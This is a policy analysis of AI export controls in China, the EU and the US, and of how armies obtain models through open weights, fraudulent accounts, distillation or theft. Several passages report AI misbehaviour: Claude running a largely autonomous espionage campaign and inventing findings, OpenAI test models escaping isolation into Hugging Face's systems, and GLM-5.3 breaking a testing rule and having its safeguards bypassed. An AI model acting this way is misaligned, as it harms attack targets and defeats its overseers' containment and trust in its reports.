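If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, about 7 trillion tokens would be enough. A parameter count therefore suits China's industry better than a count of operations, but it is easier to evade, since a developer could design a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. Alibaba seems unlikely to do this, because in September, before the draft appeared, it announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

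The third test covers models that rank in the global top ten at the time of export. Public rankings of overall performance, specialized skills, number of calls, safety or training efficiency would all count, but the draft doesn't specify whose rankings to use. Colville suggests Artificial Analysis and OpenRouter as possible sources in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. A cheap DeepSeek model with middling scores could qualify just because many programmers use it. No one can say in advance which models this test would cover, and a model that needs a license in January might not need one in June if others have overtaken it.

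Models can also need a license under an entry covering those trained on "important data", which China's internet regulator defines broadly as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy or public safety. This entry is separate from the 2-trillion test, although The Straits Times merges the two. A model is exempt if the important data were legally public, or if they made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer met several safety conditions. JT&N points out that the entry applies to the model even if the data never leave China.

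The bans are narrower, covering models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class, and AI that writes and disguises malicious code well enough to attack critical systems. AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would only need a license. The draft would also ban exporting high-performance AI agents for highly sensitive settings, including national defense. It is unclear whether this ban covers agents built for a foreign army or only those that serve China's own sensitive systems.

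### Access, installation and published weights

The Commerce Ministry answered questions about the draft on the day it came out, and IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints the full text. The ministry says the central issue is whether restricted technology leaves China. The table applies the ministry's answers to a model that meets one of the three tests. The last column is partly inference from the registration rules.

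| What a Chinese vendor does | If the draft becomes final | In early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers foreign requests through an API or app | No technology license | Probably no registration |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | License | Registration |
| Runs it on the vendor's own cloud abroad | Automatic license | Unclear |
| Publishes new weights | Automatic license | Unclear |
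| Sends someone weights that are already public | No control | Probably no registration |

Under the draft, a Chinese company would not need a technology license to provide remote access to a restricted model, so it could open accounts for both the Indian and the Pakistani army. The US Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic, by contrast, required a license for remote access. China's ministry exempts only restricted models, so the exemption may not help a company whose model falls under one of the bans.

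Weights that are already public stay outside the controls, so anyone can still download Kimi K3. Publishing the next model of that size would require an automatic license, which the ministry says companies should receive almost as soon as they apply. American law requires no license to publish an ordinary model. Colville asks whether the automatic license will be little more than paperwork or a new way to control China's open-weight developers. It could easily become a means of control, because the government would know about each release beforehand and could slow approvals if its policy changed. ChinaTalk notes that developers have a reason to publish large models before the list becomes final. They would still need a license to export the training code and data-processing methods that most of them keep private.

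The draft doesn't divide customers into friends and adversaries. The ministry says the draft targets no particular country, though it promises easier treatment for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Officials could still refuse to license a sale to the Pentagon, but the entries cover the technology and include no specific rules on foreign armies.

### TikTok and Manus

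China first used the Catalogue to control AI in August 2020, when the Trump administration was forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The ministries added speech and text recognition and technology for personalized recommendations, which is central to TikTok. Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020) reports that a company needed a letter of intent from the authorities before negotiating an export, and a permit before the transfer. This gave Beijing a say in the TikTok sale. The rules also covered transfers within a single company, so ByteDance couldn't avoid them by sending the algorithm to its American subsidiary.

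Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to let Meta buy it. China's Commerce Ministry looked at the deal, and then a security review led by the country's planning agency forced the companies to reverse it. In ChinaTalk's view, Announcement No. 48 turns this case into a general rule, because companies now have to register when technology in China comes under foreign control. Moving its head office would not exempt a company. But the requirement applies to technology in China, so a start-up that wrote all its code after leaving would have a better argument than Manus did.

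### China's rules on foreign armies

China's dual-use export controls do take the customer into account. A December 2024 notice barred exports of dual-use items to American military users. On January 6, 2026, the Commerce Ministry banned exports of all dual-use items to Japanese military users, for military uses, and to anyone else whose use would strengthen Japan's armed forces (蒋, 熊 and 时, 2026, *中国出口管制的常态化演进*). In July, after the European Union sanctioned 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong over Russia, the ministry put 14 European organizations on its own restricted list (MOFCOM, 2026).

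These bans apply only to items on China's dual-use list, which has no general entry for AI models but is expanding to cover some AI-related software. From December 29, 2026, companies will need a license to export certain robots and related software, including systems for training the AI models that control walking robots, according to UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026). Once that software is on the list, the bans should also cover its sale to the Japanese or American armed forces.

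### Europe's dual-use regulation

The European Union's main export law is Regulation 2021/821. It requires authorization from a national authority to export any dual-use item listed in its Annex I from the Union. Annex I has entries for advanced computers and encryption, but none for model weights. A French company could therefore send a general-purpose model to most foreign customers without authorization, unless one of the regulation's catch-all controls applied.

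The catch-all in Article 4 covers unlisted items meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. The regulation defines military end use more narrowly than American law does. The term covers building the item into military equipment, using production, test or analytical equipment to develop, make or maintain military equipment, and using unfinished products in an arms factory. A model built into a military drone fits this definition, but one that translates documents for a general staff probably doesn't.

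The exporter's duties also differ: under American rules, a company that knows of a forbidden use needs a license, while an exporter in the EU that is aware of one must tell its national authority, which decides whether to require authorization. The authority can also contact the exporter first, much as Commerce does with an is-informed letter.

The military catch-all may not cover China. The regulation recognizes only embargoes imposed by a decision or common position of the EU's Council, a decision of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding resolution of the UN Security Council. Europe's arms embargo on China is a political declaration that heads of government made in Madrid in June 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square. It contains one phrase about an embargo on the arms trade and no list of goods, and member states have interpreted it differently.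 On a literal reading of the regulation, the French company could sell its unlisted model to a Chinese army institute without a license, a gap similar to the one in the American rule on military end users.

A member state can also stop such a sale under Article 9, which allows controls on unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used it in 2023 for chipmaking machines. Britain, which has had its own rules since it left the EU, closed a similar gap in 2022 by adding China to the destinations subject to its military end-use control.

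EU law tightly restricts AI sales to Russia. The EU's formal arms embargo, in force since July 2014, covers services related to military activities as well as weapons. Since February 2022, Regulation 833/2014 has also banned exports of listed dual-use items to any Russian customer, with few exceptions. In October 2025 the EU's nineteenth sanctions package banned European companies from providing AI and high-performance computing services to the Russian government or to companies established in Russia. A French vendor therefore can't rely on the argument that remote access isn't an export. The EU changes these sanctions several times a year, so sellers have to check the current text.

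European law also requires governments to consider how a sale might affect the customer's neighbors, which the American rules on military customers do not. A 2008 common position requires member states to refuse an arms export if there is a clear risk that the buyer would use it aggressively against another country or to press a territorial claim by force. Authorities also consider this risk when they review licenses for dual-use items. If a French company wanted to sell targeting software to both India and Pakistan, officials would at least have to consider how each sale might affect the other country. The requirement applies only to exports that need a license, so it would not cover an ordinary general-purpose model.

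### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Many entries on the American and European lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use items. It succeeded the Western allies' Cold War controls, but its members include Russia. The United States, Japan, Britain, India, Turkey, South Africa and nearly all EU members also belong. China, Pakistan, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are not members.

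The Wassenaar Arrangement isn't a treaty. Governments propose changes to a common munitions list and a common dual-use list, technical experts discuss them during the year, and the members normally adopt them at a meeting each December. Each government then writes the changes into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. One of the Arrangement's stated purposes is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use technology, which is a danger when two rivals are both being armed, but a member can sell to both without the other members' permission.

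Every change to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists needs consensus, so Russia can veto a new entry. A worldwide control on model weights would therefore need the agreement of a country that was reportedly one of the intended customers in OpenAI's countries plan. Other members have complained that Russia has blocked many proposals since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and some have responded by adopting matching controls outside the Arrangement. The United States did this for quantum computers and other items in September 2024, and the EU's 2025 update of Annex I included items on which members had not reached consensus. A similar group could control model weights without Russia's agreement, but China, whose companies publish some of the best weights, would also be outside the group.

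No entry on the dual-use list names AI models or their weights. The entries for "neural computers" and neural-network chips cover hardware. Another entry covers software specially designed to generate or deliver "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's defenses. A vendor that built a model solely to produce such tools might need a license under that entry. A general-purpose model that is also good at hacking is much harder to describe as specially designed for that purpose. The lists also exclude software in the public domain, so even a new entry for weights would probably not cover published models. The lists could change at the 2026 meeting.

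The other multilateral regimes deal with particular weapons. Russia belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime, and both Russia and China belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Neither is in the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons. The regimes' software entries could cover an AI system designed for one of these fields, but none of the regimes controls general-purpose models.

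### A vendor in a third country

Suppose a company in Singapore has trained its own general-purpose model and wants to sell copies to both the Pentagon and a Chinese army institute. American, Chinese and European law may each apply to the company because of something it uses or someone it employs, but none applies simply because it sells AI.

| Link | American rules | Chinese rules | European rules |
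|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | License to bring in advanced chips; limit on running them for Chinese customers | Possible claims over hardware that contains Chinese rare earths | Few for chips bought outside Europe |
| Software | Cover US-origin models, and foreign products with enough controlled US software | Cover unpublished core technology from China once the draft is final | Cover listed items exported from the EU |
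| Staff | Limits on US citizens and permanent residents | Limits on Chinese citizens who supply listed dual-use items | Russia sanctions bind EU nationals everywhere |
| Ownership | Few for a separately incorporated subsidiary | Registration when technology in China comes under foreign control | EU parents must try to stop subsidiaries from undermining Russia sanctions |

The company most likely depends on American chips, so the November 2026 rule affects both its chip supply and how much computing it can offer Chinese customers from its own data center. The computing limit doesn't apply if the company sends the institute a copy of the model and the institute supplies the computers. Because the United States has repealed its control on model weights, training a model on those chips doesn't generally bring the model under American law, though BIS could argue otherwise for certain customers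 on the Entity List.

The American limits on help with weapons and military intelligence would apply to any American engineers on staff, but the company could assign that work to others. If it used unpublished technology from a Chinese partner, the partner would have to register the deal now and would need a license if the final list still included the technology. Building on a published Qwen model would avoid both requirements.

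China has also begun to regulate what foreigners do with its goods. In February 2026 it put 20 Japanese organizations on its control list and forbade foreign companies and individuals to transfer dual-use items of Chinese origin to them (蒋 and 熊, 2026, *中国出口管制快讯*). In October 2025 it had gone further, claiming authority over certain foreign-made products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, according to Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025). China suspended those rules in November 2025 for a year. They wouldn't affect a vendor that sells only model weights, but one that also sells hardware should check whether they apply again.

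If the Singapore company owned its model outright, used no American staff for the Chinese contract and sent each customer only a file, both sales would probably be lawful. Singapore has its own export law, but its control list follows the multilateral regimes and its catch-all provision is aimed at weapons of mass destruction. Under the draft rules, a Chinese company could also lawfully sell remote access to several rival governments. Companies almost anywhere can lawfully publish model weights for everyone. A sale to both the American and the Russian armed forces would be harder, since the United States and the EU both sanction foreign companies that supply Russia's military industry.

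Even a lawful sale could ruin the Singapore company. BIS could put it on the Entity List or refuse licenses for its next chips, and the Pentagon would probably not buy from a supplier to the Chinese army. If the company dropped the Chinese customer to satisfy Washington, it might get into trouble with the Chinese government. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from 深圳市商务发展促进中心, a trade office in Shenzhen, reports that in April 2026 China issued a 20-article regulation against "improper" foreign jurisdiction over its citizens and organizations. Nobody yet knows how China will apply it to a foreign company that refuses a sale because of American rules, but a vendor with other business in China would have to take the risk seriously.

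## How do rival militaries get AI systems that nobody sold them?

A military that can't buy a foreign AI model can download one whose weights are public, use accounts that someone else opened, train its own model on a better model's answers, or steal unreleased weights. Downloading is the easiest method and has the clearest record of military use.

### One model, two armies

Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military chatbot on Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published. Six researchers from three institutions, two of which were under the army's Academy of Military Science, described the tool, ChatBIT, in a paper that June. They further trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could process intelligence and answer commanders' questions. They wrote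 that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but didn't explain how they had measured this or say whether the army used the tool.

Meta's license prohibited military use, and the company called the Chinese army's use of Llama unauthorized. But Meta had no account to close and no realistic way to enforce the license in Beijing. Days after the Reuters report, Meta exempted American defense agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, from the ban, and extended the exemption to several close allies. Both countries' militaries could then build on Llama without buying it from Meta.

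The military value of ChatBIT was probably small, since Llama 2 was almost a year old by the time of the paper. China's armed forces have since turned mainly to Chinese models. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, and that the company appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the army and the defense industry. That October, Reuters reviewed army tenders and found a dozen from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters also described a military vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that ran on DeepSeek and could drive itself on support missions. Tenders show what officers want to buy but not whether the systems work, and contractors have a commercial reason to mention a fashionable model.

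DeepSeek and Qwen are domestic products for the Chinese army, so American controls can slow their development only by restricting chips and access to American models. The chip controls may matter less over time because DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

What happened with Llama could happen again with a stronger model. On December 1, 2026, Amazon published the weights of Ergo. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks it first among American open-weight models and about six months behind the best closed ones. American export rules don't cover published weights, so armies in China, India and Pakistan can download it.

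### Accounts that someone else opened

In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude and linked them to the Chinese state. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the hackers must have hidden their location or their employer. Anthropic disclosed the campaign that November under the name GTG-1002. It was the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous cyberattack at scale.

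The hackers built software around Claude's coding agent that passed it one task after another. Woodward and Rogoyski say the agent looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords, sorted stolen data and wrote reports on its own work. People stepped in only at a few decision points. The group went after roughly thirty targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and got into a small number of them. The group's tools were mostly open source and not very sophisticated. Claude exaggerated its findings and made some up, so the hackers had to check its results by hand.

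Both the attribution and the estimate of how much of the work Claude did come from Anthropic, and only Anthropic could see the logs. Disclosing the campaign embarrassed the company by showing that its safeguards had failed, which makes the basic story more credible, but the disclosure also advertised what Claude could do.

Resellers provide this kind of access on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic said that one network of intermediaries had run more than 20,000 fraudulent Claude accounts at the same time, mixing suspicious requests with ordinary ones. The people behind those accounts were apparently commercial developers, not soldiers, but an intelligence service could use the same resellers. Still, an army that relies on such accounts is in a much weaker position than one that has downloaded a model, because the provider can close them. Anthropic closed the GTG-1002 accounts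 as it found them, and the group kept only what it had already stolen.

### Learning from another model's answers

With distillation, a developer uses the answers to train its own model, which keeps working after the account is gone.

DeepSeek has shown how well this works with models it was free to use. In January 2025 it trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model. The trained model solved about 73% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead gave the same Qwen model the kind of trial-and-error training that had produced R1, the model solved 47%.

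American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models without permission. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this before a House committee in February 2026. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

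If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, 16 million of them come to

16 × 10⁶ × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens.

Developers train leading models on trillions of tokens, so the 16 million answers could not have replaced ordinary training. But they could have improved particular skills a good deal, since they were twenty times as many as the examples DeepSeek used on Qwen.

The White House took up the accusation in late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3. It suggested sanctions and a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarizes an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded with an open letter against restrictions on open models. OpenAI and Google signed a day later, and the letter soon had 235 corporate signatures. @IT also notes that vendors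 allege breaches of their terms of service rather than copyright infringement, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights.

According to Tom's Hardware, several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. DeepSeek said in 2025 that it had not deliberately copied OpenAI's reasoning examples into R1, though its web training data could have contained text written by OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because most of the evidence is in the American companies' logs.

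The Decoder proposes uneven ability as evidence of distillation. Kimi K3 does well on general tests but poorly at writing working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and distillation might explain why, since a model trained on another's answers could miss skills the questions didn't cover. This is the outlet's own inference, and a developer's choice of training data could also make a model uneven, which would be a simpler explanation. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the company's internal hacking test, that version scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar one trained without the precautions, though nobody has verified these figures.

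Outsiders have good evidence that distillation works, but much weaker evidence of how much it has contributed to Chinese models. If the accusations of distillation are right, the Chinese army could benefit without distilling anything itself, because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights.

### Stealing the weights

An army that stole a model's weights would have the same file as a buyer, but no updates or help from the vendor. No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model, but this is only mildly reassuring because a successful thief would try to keep the owner from noticing.

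Weights have leaked in less dramatic ways. In March 2023 someone posted the first version of Llama online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In early 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an older model. Spies have also taken secrets other than weights. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. Those files would help someone build the computers needed to train a model.

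The most detailed public assessment is still *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the research organization RAND published in 2024. It lists 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five levels of security. The fifth is meant to stop most operations by the most capable states, and RAND judged it out of reach at the time. Developers have strengthened their defenses since then, but Anthropic said its own May 2025 upgrade was meant to stop most attackers, excluding state programs that specifically target the company.

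A later incident gives little reason for confidence in companies' defenses. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how, in July 2026, several OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards escaped what the company thought was an isolated test. They reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts published models, by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. Hugging Face may have weaker defenses than a closed laboratory. But if test software could do this, a determined intelligence service with similar tools has a fair chance of breaking into many technology companies.

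### How far behind are the free models?

Withholding a closed model can delay a rival military only until it gets something equally good. Theft could end that delay at any time, and nobody can measure how likely it is. Rivals can also download open-weight models, and the time these take to match closed models is easier to measure. Researchers take an open-weight model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it.

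Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests of general ability, and Raschka uses a similar index from the firm Artificial Analysis. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, run their own tests. In May 2026, CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with the frontier on overall ability (CAISI 2026). In its July study of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, it also assessed hacking separately (CAISI 2026). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* are also about hacking.

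| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The leaders since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
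| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |

The figures differ partly because they come from different tests. A lag also grows every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the lag on new or private ones may be longer. All these lags are counted from the closed model's public release, but the developer, and perhaps its government, had the model earlier.

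It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. AISI found that the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. But Tom's Hardware reports an estimate from November 2026 that the gap could grow to nine months, because Chinese developers have lost access to rented chips and American companies have made distillation harder. In some fields the lag is already longer than average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning from photographs of furniture assembly.

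A weaker model may also partly make up for its disadvantage by being cheaper. One attempt at AISI's simulated attack on a company cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Anthropic's models. Repeated attempts help only with tasks the model sometimes completes.

### What the test of Kimi K3 found

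UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 just before Moonshot published its weights in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with the best American closed models and with GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking.

The first test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and measures how far the model gets toward a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The gap was widest at the last step, where the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never reached it, while the best American models reached it in an average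 of 20 of the 41 cases.

In the second test, each model attacked a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Best American closed models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None reported |

The testers concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting these attacks.

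These results have several limitations. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it included a deliberate path for the attacker. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less out of those models. Kimi K3's position in the overall ranking depends on ExploitBench alone. The assessment measures only hacking, which is a small part of what an army might want from a general-purpose model.

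The results were soon out of date too. In August, Z.ai said its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. The security company Irregular then ran the published model through 13 attack scenarios. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen a similar pattern in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

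GLM-5.3 also repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach the right answer, even when the testers had forbidden it to. An officer deciding how much freedom to give such a system would have to consider that.

### Who does the delay hold back?

A lag of about half a year is useful only if it delays the right people. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer deciding whether to publish a dangerous but useful AI system it already has. The model has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as foreign states, can steal weights, distill a model or use a foreign one. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, have fewer of these options, and opportunistic attackers have almost none.

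If the developer withholds the model, each group waits a random time for an adequate substitute. A group without one has the same chance of getting it in the next month, however long it has already waited. If λ is a group's rate of success per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). The value that publication would add for the group at that date is this chance multiplied by the model's usefulness to the group.

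Commey's baseline uses λ = 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. These are assumptions, not measurements. With usefulness set to 1 for everyone, they give the following after one year:

| Group | Average wait | Already has a substitute | Publication adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Almost none | Nearly 1 |

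When adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding a capability gives adversaries more time with it than defenders get, but this alone doesn't mean the developer should publish. Suppose that each unit of capability does as much harm in an adversary's hands as it does good in a defender's. Publication then has a net benefit of 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11, before counting the opportunists, who gain the most, and the losses from being unable to recall the weights. Even modest crime by opportunists could outweigh that benefit. If adversaries find substitutes quickly enough, publication can become the better choice, but in some cases no rate of substitution is high enough.

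Commey also considers giving defenders the model first. This creates a real head start only if they finish their protective work before adversaries find a substitute and before the general release. If defenders complete the work at a rate μ and the private period lasts τ years, the chance of that is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

If λ = 0.95 and the private period lasts five months, defenders who need three months on average succeed about 71% of the time, and those who need a year succeed about 29% of the time. The three-month and one-year figures are invented. The head start therefore helps a software company that can fix its product within weeks much more than an army that needs years to replace old equipment.

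In the model, the groups find substitutes independently, which fits theft and distillation but not the open-weight route. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Chinese intelligence officers and British hospital technicians could download it on the same day. If most substitutes arrive this way, adversaries have less of an advantage than in the baseline, though defenders may still need longer to find the computers and staff to use them. Commey finds that each of the release policies he compares is best under some assumptions, and that the results depend heavily on the range of values he allows. The model is more useful for identifying what officials need to measure than for choosing a policy.

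### A head start, and who gets to use it

The best evidence that a delay can be valuable comes from Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complex cyberattacks by itself. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.3 offered strong abilities of the same kind to everyone. The researchers got around its safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated attempts, while the same simple techniques failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which lobbies for export controls and competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. Defenders may not have fixed every flaw they found, but on updated machines, GLM-5.3's users can no longer exploit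 the ones fixed before its release.

The advantage can also last longer than five months. If the lag stays about the same, a rival army that depends on free models will have this year's abilities next year, when the other side has newer ones. This could matter a lot in cyber operations but probably matters less for planning and logistics, since armies usually take far longer than half a year to adopt new software.

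Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues the opposite, that freely available models are already so useful to hackers that withholding closed ones makes little difference. The Kimi K3 results count against the strong form of this argument, because Kimi K3 never completed the most serious kind of exploit, while the closed model did so about half the time. GLM-5.3 weakened this objection within weeks, though it completed only three of Irregular's 13 scenarios.

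A more persuasive objection is that allies obey controls while adversaries evade them. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's newest models stopped British government testers from using them, whereas the GTG-1002 hackers had used Claude for espionage even though it was already off limits to China. Legitimate users can also be blocked without any order. When Hugging Face sought help from closed American models during a cyberattack, their safeguards blocked its requests, so it defended itself with a Chinese GLM model, as @IT recounts.

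Poorer countries may bear even more of the burden. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that for states without large data centers, published models are one of the few ways to have AI of their own. If governments restrict these models and offer nothing in return, users will turn to smuggled chips, unapproved services or suppliers outside Western rules, where nobody can watch what they do. This argument concerns limits on publishing weights, which American law doesn't currently impose on ordinary models. It applies less to a company that keeps its best model closed while others continue to publish theirs.

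Both sides have a point because withholding a model from rivals doesn't require withholding it from allies. In the spring, Anthropic let defenders use the model but withheld it from the public. Commerce's June order took the newer models away from the defenders as well.

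## Would export controls have stopped a sale to both sides?

In the fall of 2017, OpenAI could have asked China and Russia for money without breaking American export rules, and could probably have promised each of them access to a future general AI. Export law would have mattered mainly once the company had something to deliver. Even then, a general-purpose model would have faced looser rules than it does now.

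### The rules in force in 2017

The Export Control Reform Act, the basis for today's dual-use rules, became law on August 13, 2018. Before that, the older export statute had lapsed, and an executive order of August 2001 kept the EAR in force under a law on economic emergencies (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use*, 2020). This made little difference to exporters, since a willful violation could already bring twenty years in prison. But several parts of the current test were then weaker or missing.

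The most important example is the military end-use rule, which BIS wrote for China in June 2007 and extended to Russia in September 2014, according to Bureau of Industry and Security (2014). Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'Military end uses' in the People's Republic of China* gives the wording from shortly before the 2020 expansion, which was probably much the same in 2017. The rule then covered only listed items for both countries, so it did not stop a vendor from sending an unlisted model to either army. Even the sale of a listed item to the Chinese military fell under the rule only if the exporter knew the item was for a military end use.

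The definition of military end use was also narrower before 2020. It included the "use" of military equipment, which meant operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. In 2020 BIS made any one of these sufficient, which suggests that exporters could previously argue that all six were required. A listed product that helped sailors operate a warship but not overhaul it might not have been covered. The 2020 change also added common encryption software to the list, so in 2017 the software around an installed model probably wouldn't have triggered the rule either.

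BIS received only two or three license applications a year under this rule, and thought more exporters didn't apply because they expected a refusal. Officials judged each case by whether the item would materially contribute to the buyer's military capabilities, and a working general AI surely would have.

Export controls could also reach an unlisted model. BIS could notify a company that "any item" needed a license because of the risk of military use in China or Russia. It could also quickly add a new kind of item to the control list through the holding category 0Y521, as it did in January 2020 for some AI software that analyzes satellite and aerial images. So in 2017 the government could probably have stopped OpenAI from delivering a copy to either army, if it knew about the sale.

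Whether the arms rules applied would have depended on what the AI turned out to be. A general-purpose model was not on the Munitions List, but the State Department's policy was to add items that gave a critical military or intelligence advantage. A system as powerful as OpenAI's executives imagined might have met that standard, but it didn't exist in 2017, so there was nothing to classify. Engineers who helped a foreign army connect an AI to its weapons would have needed approval then, as they do now.

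### Asking, promising and delivering

The countries plan combined a request for money with a promise of something later. The law in 2017 treated both very differently from a delivery.

| Act | Dual-use rules | Arms rules | Other American law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a government for money | No control | No control, unless the request included an offer of weapons to China | Sanctions on some Russian bodies; investment review if the money bought control |
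| Promising future access | Little, unless the parties planned to export without a required license | Approval needed to propose a weapons sale to China | The same |
| Delivering a copy | License for listed items, or after a notice from BIS | License if the system counted as a weapon | Sanctions |
| Providing remote access | Probably not an export | Approval for help with weapons | Sanctions, which also covered services |

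Asking for money is not an export, so other laws came closer to covering it than export controls did. In December 2016 the Treasury had blocked two Russian intelligence services, the GRU and the FSB, which barred Americans from taking their money or doing other business with them. A law of August 2017 also required the President to penalize anyone who knowingly did significant business with Russia's defense or intelligence sectors. But a Russian civilian ministry, or nearly any part of the Chinese government, could probably still have bid.

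PC Gamer describes the plan as a way to make states compete to invest in OpenAI, which raises the question of foreign investment review. At the time, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an interagency panel led by the Treasury, could review a deal only if it might give a foreigner control of an American business. OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shares to sell. A donation or an advance payment for future access would not have given Beijing control unless it came with power over the laboratory's decisions. In August 2018, Congress let the panel review some minority investments as well, but the panel probably still could not have reviewed an advance payment that gave a government no stake or special rights.

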